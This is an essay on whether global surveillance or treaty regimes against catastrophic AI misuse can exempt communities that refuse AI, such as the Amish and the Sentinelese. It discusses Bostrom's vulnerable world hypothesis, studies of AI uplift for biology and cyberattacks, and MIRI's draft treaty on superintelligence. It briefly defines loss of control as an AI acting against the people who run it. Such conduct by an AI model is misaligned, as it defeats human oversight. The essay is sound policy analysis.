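# Global security regimes against catastrophic AI misuse and the communities that refuse AI

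## Catastrophic AI misuse, global security regimes and communities that refuse AI

Catastrophic AI misuse means people using artificial intelligence to cause mass death or the collapse of the systems a society depends on, chiefly by releasing a pathogen or attacking computer networks. A global security regime is a standing set of rules, monitoring and enforcement meant to prevent such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that some future technologies may make it necessary to monitor everyone on Earth, and others would ban the development of dangerous AI in every country. These proposals rest on the claim that protection fails if any place stays outside the regime.

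That claim has an awkward consequence for abstaining communities, which are groups, peoples or states that have decided not to use or develop advanced AI, or that live without it. These communities did not build the dangerous technology and have forgone most of its benefits, but a regime without gaps would still monitor their land, and perhaps their homes.

### Misuse and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to guide, separates "malicious use" of AI from "malfunctions". Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a person intends harm and uses AI to help cause it. Malfunctions include loss of control, where an AI acts against the wishes of the people who made it or run it, even if nobody intends harm.

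Loss of control and misuse call for different kinds of monitoring, which matters for anyone who has refused AI. An authority trying to prevent loss of control has to monitor mainly the few organisations able to build the most powerful systems, and a farming village without computers is plainly not one of them. To prevent misuse, it has to monitor anybody who might want to do harm and could get hold of a capable model. That makes the village harder to rule out, because a visitor with a laptop and some laboratory equipment could work there.

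Many documents treat the dangers of AI together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), to which Chinese and foreign experts contributed, has a single category for catastrophic risks that includes both loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines catastrophic consequences as widespread, difficult to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival, but sets no minimum death toll. By that test, a ransomware attack that closes one hospital is not a catastrophe, even if patients die, while an attack that closed most of the world's hospitals for months might be. Many cases between these two are unclear. The conference also concedes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still not understood well enough.

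### How much AI helps attackers

Researchers use "uplift" to mean what a person can do with AI beyond what they could do with ordinary tools such as a search engine.

The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

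On the headline number, then, AI did not help. But so few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval running from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight hindrance and with a great deal of help. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. (Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.)

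This result would be reassuring if chatbots failed to help because biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from doing the work by hand. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans tested that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), using the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA on a computer. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method for their last attempt, so 41% of those who were properly prepared succeeded, a respectable rate for beginners. Bad advice from the models explains at least some of the other failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

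Rodriguez's team came from RAND, a research institute, and SecureBio, which works to prevent biological catastrophes and so has a stake in the warning. But the recount is based on what people wrote down at the bench. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

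AI already gives novices substantial help with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to AI reached over 17% accuracy on such tasks, compared with about 5% for those without it. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic writes that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer offer that assurance for its current models.

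The cyber evidence is more recent and shows rising capability more clearly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public record on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, and Epoch AI judged these two skills separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months).

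The evidence on finding weaknesses is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and a bigger budget can raise the count without a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that people had already audited heavily. Epoch AI still concluded that wide access to such abilities would force defenders to patch much faster or face many more successful attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

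A model's benchmark score doesn't measure what an unskilled person can do with it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran the cyber counterpart of the biology trial, with 157 participants and models from 2025. AI's help in completing whole attacks was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained people, which hints that beginners gain most.

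Events outside the laboratory have moved faster than the trials. Anthropic reports that some of the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved individuals who each sustained campaigns against many victims. The company judges that this would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. The attackers used models less capable than Mythos. Anthropic also describes five cases of scientists using its models for biological research that could be used for good or harm, but does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

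The cyber cases are espionage, theft and extortion, and none comes near a catastrophe as defined here. The record up to December 2026 shows that AI has made serious attacks easier to carry out, most clearly in cyberspace, but not that an ordinary person with a chatbot can kill millions. The best laboratory trial doesn't rule this out for current models, because the ones it tested are now well over a year old. Anyone who proposes rules that bind the whole world is therefore asking people to accept a burden based on a forecast. That may be reasonable, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for the catastrophe, but it is harder to ask this of someone who has never used the technology.

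### Who refuses AI, and what they refuse

Refusing AI can mean declining to use it. Avoiding dependence on it is harder, because a hospital or a grain merchant may use AI on the refuser's behalf. Some people object to being governed by AI, with officials and police acting on what a system has computed about them. Others do not want to live in a world that AI has shaped, and no one can avoid that alone.

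Some people are already governed by AI. Anthropic found that a customer, probably a consultant to Mali's intelligence service, had used its Claude model to build a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform can produce an AI-written dossier on any phone number. A Malian herder with a basic handset may have an entry there without ever having used AI. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not stop the platform, which runs on local models.

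Peoples without contact, such as the Sentinelese of India's Andaman Islands, turn all outsiders away, and as a result they neither use AI nor depend on it. They have taken no position on AI itself, and they cannot take one on a security regime because nobody could explain it to them without ending their isolation. Others decide whether AI governs them. If a coastguard patrolled their waters with autonomous drones, for example, it would do so without their knowledge.

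Communities that choose technologies selectively, such as the Amish, come closest to deliberately refusing AI. Brian Boyd's *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes how the Amish weigh each device, from roller skates to power tools, against the *Ordnung*, their rule of life, and how different Amish communities reach somewhat different answers. Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" in *Seveneves* (2015) for the choices that cultures make about which technologies to admit. In his telling, every culture makes such choices, and the Amish are unusual in knowing that they do. Such a community refuses to use AI, and to depend on it where that would damage the common life, but it may accept much else, including trade with neighbours who use AI every day.

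Boyd wants other communities to decide about AI in the same way, together with friends, congregations and school boards. He objects to anyone who speaks for all of humanity, including AI companies and the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for shutting down AI development everywhere. Boyd thinks such talk keeps actual communities from considering what they want. Yet the same essay calls for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, with restrictions in international law as a partial step. A community cannot keep such weapons away by declining to own them, so even an advocate of local choice supports a general rule when the harm comes from outside the community.

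Unlike the Amish, a state that refused AI would have borders, police and a seat at treaty talks. It could keep AI out of its courts and ministries and forbid companies to train models on its soil, thereby refusing to use AI, to be governed by it and, to a large extent, to depend on it. It might also be refusing on behalf of citizens who would have liked to use AI. Low use does not necessarily mean refusal. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but people may not use AI because they lack the money or an internet connection, rather than because they decided against it.

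Individuals who abstain from AI while living among its users have the least room to do so. They can avoid chatbots, but they can do little about the AI used by their bank, employer or tax office. They also have no territory that a security regime could exempt, and a monitoring system cannot distinguish them from the people around them.

People who refuse AI may disagree about a security regime. Someone who gave up AI for fear of catastrophe might welcome worldwide monitoring, while an Amish elder might object to surveillance cameras more than to chatbots.

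### Why refusal does not keep the danger out

Economists call a good non-excludable when nobody can keep others from receiving it, and the idea also applies to harms. Suppose someone uses an AI model to help build a contagious virus and releases it in a busy airport. Because the virus spreads through contact between people, an Amish farmer who sells at a weekly market can catch it as readily as a programmer can, even if he has refused AI all his life. If a security regime stops the attacker beforehand, it protects the farmer too, and he can't decline that protection any more than others can withhold it from him.

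Complete isolation is a partial exception. A people who meet no outsiders might escape a pandemic altogether, for as long as no boat lands.

The fact that a security regime protects everyone does not mean that everyone must be subject to it. A lighthouse serves every ship that passes, and one keeper can run it. A dyke also protects everyone behind it, but it fails at its lowest point, so every stretch has to hold. Whether protection against AI misuse works like the lighthouse or the dyke depends on what attackers need, where they can get it and how easily they can move.

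The first question is whether a global security regime against catastrophic AI misuse must cover everyone or could exempt communities that refuse AI and still work. The second is whether anyone can justify the regime to those communities. The second question matters much less if exemptions are safe. If they are not, it remains open, because a regime's need for people's compliance does not by itself give them a reason they have to accept.

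## The vulnerable-world argument for monitoring everyone

The best-known argument that protection, like the dyke, has to hold at every point comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one so far, and Bostrom attributes this to luck because inventors have not been especially careful.

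Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep that secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have to tell them why. If the government closed the physics departments, idle students would work out the reason. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some, and bombs would start destroying cities. The version Bostrom calls optimistic ends with police raids on private homes, paid informants and executions on the spot for possessing forbidden materials.

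This shows that the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon was a fact about physics that nobody chose or knew in advance, though it doesn't make a black ball likely.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

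He defines that condition, which is roughly the world as it is, by three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems when states believe their vital security is at stake. Human motives vary widely, so that many people act from self-interest and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them.

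Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. With about 8.3 billion people alive, 15% is roughly 1.25 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the consequences become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing.

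Nick Bostrom arrives at policing by ruling out the alternatives. Halting all invention is unrealistic, and he thinks it would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous research only postpones the threat. Secrecy fails once someone else makes the same discovery. Governments can guard scarce ingredients such as uranium, but not common materials such as glass. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. That leaves preventive policing within states and much stronger governance between them.

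### Why only some vulnerabilities call for watching individuals

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, according to who would bring the devastation about.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups in the apocalyptic residual | Preventive policing in every state |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first wins | A few powerful actors, mostly states | Global governance |
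| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many ordinary actors, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody on purpose | More caution, if every other developer is cautious too |

Global warming builds up slowly, so a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. States decide whether to launch a first strike, so cameras in their villages would not prevent one. Bostrom adds that stronger control at home may even make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that could tax and conscript effectively.

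Type 1 is different because even one successful attack may be intolerable, and the attacker doesn't fear punishment. The authorities have to intervene beforehand, without knowing whom to watch. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is over 8,000 people in today's population. If each could destroy a city, about 80 cities would be lost even if the police stopped 99% of them. If any one of them could start a pandemic that killed billions, even stopping 99.99% would leave roughly an even chance of disaster. This is why he asks for "extremely high reliability", which no police force has achieved against any crime.

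The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. Civilisation would probably survive in a world where such teams could each make one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, but it probably would not last more than a few years if they could make a virus that kills billions when released at one spot. Whether the world could withstand such a team is a much tougher test of its safety than the short laboratory trial with novices described earlier.

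Misuse of AI and loss of control over it are different types of vulnerability. An AI model that let ordinary people build pandemic viruses would create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

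### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches one possible form of such monitoring, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI interprets in real time, classifying the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.

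The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or request a better view. If that isn't enough, the officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People who carry on after repeated warnings may face arrest. Wearers may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which in the sketch include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymised clip, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them find it worrying. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose and offers the details only as illustration.

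This would be among the worst designs for a community that abstains from AI. An Amish farmer would have to carry a networked device all day, and an AI would assess what he did with his hands. On North Sentinel Island, someone would have to land and fit the islanders with tags, ending the isolation they have defended.

Bostrom also mentions a lighter version, in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. He offers it as a substitute for locking up suspects after several cities have been lost. It would spare nearly everyone who has refused AI, but its protection would be only as good as the list, which the authorities would have to draw up without first watching everyone.

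Bostrom's figure of US$140 per person per year is a hypothetical price, though readers often take it as an estimate of the cost. He writes that if the cost fell to about that level, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1% of today's world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people and a GDP of some $88 trillion, the share would have been around 1.2%. Bostrom was presumably using GDP adjusted for price differences between countries, which is much larger. On that measure, the share today is a little over 0.5%.

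A budget of $140 per wearer would not cover much human monitoring. Suppose an officer costs $14,000 a year, including a desk and a supervisor, which is low by the standards of rich countries. One officer for every hundred wearers would use up the entire budget. One for every thousand would use a tenth of it and still require more than eight million officers. AI would therefore have to do almost all the watching, so its rate of false alarms matters a great deal. Bostrom expects the system to pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That may be right for a city with a lot of crime, but an Amish district would probably save little.

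### The state that declines

Preventive policing happens inside states, so a state could decline to do it. Bostrom considers this possibility for a biological black ball so powerful that one malicious use could cause a pandemic killing billions. He writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to lack the machinery for continuous surveillance and control of its citizens. A state that refused, perhaps because it valued personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares it to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven, but says that the risk to everyone else would be far larger and that other states would have grounds for complaint.

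Bostrom's comparison of a state that refuses surveillance to a failed state fits the danger to its neighbours better than the state's conduct. A failed state cannot control its territory, whereas the state Bostrom describes may govern well in every other respect but has decided that some forms of control are wrong. He does not discuss a state that has also refused the dangerous technology and so has done nothing to create the threat. By his reasoning this would make no difference, because he considers only what an attacker could do on its soil.

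Bostrom asks for surveillance, but a parenthesis in the passage also allows "whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability. A state that could achieve this by locking up every DNA synthesiser, or by having none and searching everyone at the border, would not be delinquent. Communities without a state of their own would depend on the state responsible for monitoring them to choose such an alternative. That would be the United States for an Amish settlement and India for the Sentinelese.

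Bostrom openly accepts that holdouts might be forced to comply. For his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He is describing what would preserve civilisation, and leaves aside whether anyone would have the right to do it.

### What Bostrom leaves open

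Many readers have taken the paper as a proposal to build the Panopticon. Bostrom encourages this reading in the opening policy summary, where he states flatly that a general defence against such inventions would need worldwide surveillance in real time. He is more careful in the body of the paper. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes only that the hypothesis provides one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh the reasons against.

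He also briefly lists the dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on people with unusual lifestyles, who could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. Most abstaining communities have unusual lifestyles. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that people could live differently.

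Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build a surveillance system once a black ball was in sight, because the system would take years to set up and the warning might come only days ahead. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever later took power could simply switch it on, and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on how hard such an architecture would be to dismantle. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in panic, and that even some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

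A dormant system is only a partial relief to people who have refused AI, because the sensors would already have to be on their bodies or in their homes.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

People in the technology world often claim that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers. The economist Robin Hanson asked for data on this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post written when Bostrom first released the paper. Hanson had never seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of the three. He cited Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

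A reader pointed out in a comment under the post that this comparison leaves out thieves, who do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, training a leading AI model takes a large company, but once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The hacking campaigns that Anthropic disrupted may indicate a trend since Hanson wrote, but one company's judgement over one year falls short of the series he asked for.

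The physicist Michael Nielsen answers Hanson more directly in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He argues that dangerous weapons are rarely discovered by chance. They come from people who understand nature better than before and use that understanding to direct a search, so a quiet past is little evidence of what the next discovery will allow. Admiral William Leahy, who knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000, so energy was not what made bombs expensive. The world was protected because nobody had found a cheap way to release that energy.

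This reply does not answer Hanson's other objection. He fears that unlikely, extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. One can imagine an extreme scenario that favors more governance and an equally extreme one that counts against it, such as a permanent world tyranny, and it is very hard to weigh them. Nielsen grants that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual sense. There is therefore no agreed probability to use in Bostrom's rule that the reason is as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

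### Who would want to destroy civilisation?

Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism enlarges this group. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If worldwide surveillance slid towards totalitarianism, it could create more of the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković would rather fight totalitarianism and deradicalise potential attackers.

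Bostrom had already given a reason to expect little from shrinking the residual. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one willing attacker, a thousand or a million to devastate civilisation, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2). That removes 10% of the risk if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and 5% if it covers six, which are the figures Bostrom gives.

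The same arithmetic weakens Ćirković's warning. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be destroyers, it would only about double the risk, and a working system would reduce the risk by much more than that. The vicious circle is dangerous mainly if the surveillance is both oppressive and unreliable, as most surveillance to date has been. Ćirković's main example is a character in a novel, although he also cites scholars of totalitarianism such as Hannah Arendt. He presents his ideas as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

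Bostrom also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that people can identify the catastrophic ones and avoid developing them. A good map would narrow what the authorities have to watch, but it would also guide attackers, and he notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

### Collapse without an attacker

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim adds a fifth vulnerability, in which societies keep adopting useful technologies that depend on one another until some shock brings down the whole structure. This can happen without a black ball or anyone intending harm. If a system needs all N of its components and component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ). A system of fifty components that each fail 1% of the time therefore fails about 39% of the time. Businesses often do not know what they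 depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory.

Manheim says the collapse he fears depends on several assumptions, including that efficiency will keep taking priority over resilience in at least one critical system. If he is right, preventive policing does nothing about this danger, since there is nobody to intercept. Global governance and restrictions on technology might still help. He regards his hypothesis as compatible with Bostrom's, and Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. But Bostrom also writes that the two together would make continued technological development safe, which does not follow if the accumulation of individually harmless inventions is itself a danger.

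Manheim draws on ecology, where a system is hardier when different species can do the same job. Engineers usually remove such duplication to save money. He does not mention abstaining communities, but by his reasoning the rest of the world has a selfish interest in them. A farming people who need no satellites or remote servers could still grow food after those failed. A security regime that made their daily life depend on networked sensors would remove some of that independence.

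### Defence instead of surveillance

Other critics would rather make attacks fail than catch every attacker. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Carl Shulman extrapolates from improvements in genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilisation and robotics to a world that can contain any new pathogen immediately. Societies can install these defences in advance without knowing which pathogen is coming. The danger would then be temporary, which weakens the case for a permanent regime. *The four pillars*, a more recent biodefence plan, combines protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation in buildings, early detection, and rapid medical countermeasures.

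Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, makes the political case against such monitoring in *d/acc* (2025). He wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders without giving a central authority more power, and he quotes the freedom tag as an example of what he wants to avoid. He argues that the central authority is often the source of the risk. He expects governments to exempt their own militaries from AI safety rules by default. If they do, a regime that is universal on paper could monitor a village but overlook a weapons laboratory.

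Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that would once have been five times worse than Covid. Filtered air has already slowed it, and it dies out because 60% of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that defence, unlike surveillance, can work when some people refuse to take part. In the simplest model, people who follow the advice neither catch nor pass on the virus, so if 60% follow it, the outbreak shrinks as long as each carrier would otherwise have infected fewer than 2.5 others. The other 40% can ignore the advice without ruining everyone else's protection. A community that rejected air testers would mostly be risking its own health, so nobody would need to compel it.

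Bostrom's reply rests partly on his definitions. A technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability only if devastation is extremely likely under present conditions, and he says the vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection. If good respirators would stop the virus, it was never a black ball, or no longer is. The disagreement is therefore about which weapons will exist and whether defences will be ready first. Bostrom supports outbreak monitoring and better air filters, but thinks they cover only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same doubt: defence has to succeed against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future technologies may be much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against.

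Some defences also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI tools for finding weaknesses in software can also help people exploit them, so defensive research may shift the balance towards attackers. Air filters and respirators don't carry this risk, so the defensive strategy looks more convincing for pandemics than for computer networks. Bostrom also uses pandemics as the example in his harshest criticism of states that decline surveillance. If buildings and stockpiles could reliably contain an engineered virus, the main case for watching everyone would be much weaker.

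These defences cannot do so yet, and someone has to pay for them. Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Defence would also leave some abstaining communities more exposed than others, since a village that declined filters and vaccines would depend on its neighbours to stop an outbreak before it reached the village. Effective surveillance would protect that village even if it took no precautions of its own, but would have to monitor the village too.

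One objection to his own strategy that Buterin found especially compelling is that the world may not have time to build its defences if superintelligence is only a few years away. In that case, he would consider an emergency power to cut the world's available computing capacity by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He would apply it to industrial hardware but not consumer laptops, partly to avoid forcing draconian measures on small countries.

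## Treaties that would ban dangerous AI development everywhere

Buterin's emergency power would last a year or two, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group, wants a halt that could last for decades. It expects a catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four MIRI researchers, sets out the halt as a treaty of fifteen articles, the fullest text of a worldwide ban so far. The researchers offer it as an example for governments to revise and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

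They want the halt to cover every country because a partial one would mostly change who develops dangerous AI first. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

### What the agreement would forbid

Models trained with more arithmetic operations (FLOP) have generally been more capable. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of operations instead. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² FLOP without telling anybody. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal unless the coalition grants an exception, for example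 for self-driving cars or medical technology. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected models to become dangerous.

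Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on operations without knowing where the computers are. Any group of AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents would therefore have to be kept in a declared facility, where inspectors and sensors would check what the chips were doing. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and hardly any household owns that much hardware. The threshold also fits the training limits, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10²² operations in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴.

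Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability each year with about a third as many operations as the year before, so restricting chips would not be enough if this progress continued. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on methods for training on scattered machines and on the design of better AI chips. States may not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this research, but work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal.

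To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics, and the authorities could track where they work now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Monitoring them would be far easier than running Bostrom's freedom tags, but it would still involve tracking named people because of what they know.

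Under the draft treaty, a state that suspects another of hiding a data centre can request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to grant access, and no party has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus, so either could block an inspection, even one on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it, but no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The draft treaty relies more on American and Chinese intelligence services, and on whistleblowers, whom states would offer asylum.

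The Council also appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system, and it can amend the agreement by itself. A small state that joined would accept in advance whatever the United States and China later agreed, and could escape an amendment only by withdrawing. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, adds that these two may remain the only members. The technical rules do not require this arrangement, since *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules but a council of 15 and a yearly conference in which each party has one vote.

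### Misuse as a secondary benefit

The draft targets superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list biological weapons and large cyberattacks among the dangers of AI, but think humanity could probably survive them. They present protection against misuse as a further benefit, and hope it will attract people who do not worry about loss of control.

A halt would keep attackers from getting much better models, but existing models would remain in use, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can stop people from running open-weight models that are already public. Anthropic's current models, which may already give meaningful help with dangerous biology, are not open-weight. If open-weight models reach that level before a ban begins, the ban will come too late to remove that help. An attacker who ran such a model on a few chips would not exceed any limit on training or hardware.

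Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, authorities would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more invasive.

The order of priorities also affects how much coercion the draft can justify. Article XII permits force only to prevent superintelligence. Someone might accept force against a danger of extinction but reject it against a danger that the drafters think humanity would survive.

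### What happens to a state that stays out

The prohibition has to hold everywhere, but the drafters do not need every state to sign. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other countries and suppress dangerous development in those that stay out.

Only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and the coalition would normally refuse to sell such chips to non-parties. Scher and colleagues intend this as an incentive to join, but it is a weak one for a state that doesn't want AI. Article VI also covers ordinary processors made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process, including those in modern phones and laptops. Parties may sell these to a non-party only if the coalition authorises and tracks the sale. A country that had banned AI but still used smartphones would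 therefore need the coalition's permission to import them from parties.

Article X encourages but does not require parties to help detect dangerous AI activity in non-party countries, through means such as satellite images, intercepted signals and cyber operations. Foreign agencies would find little in a country without data centres, but they would have to monitor it to confirm this.

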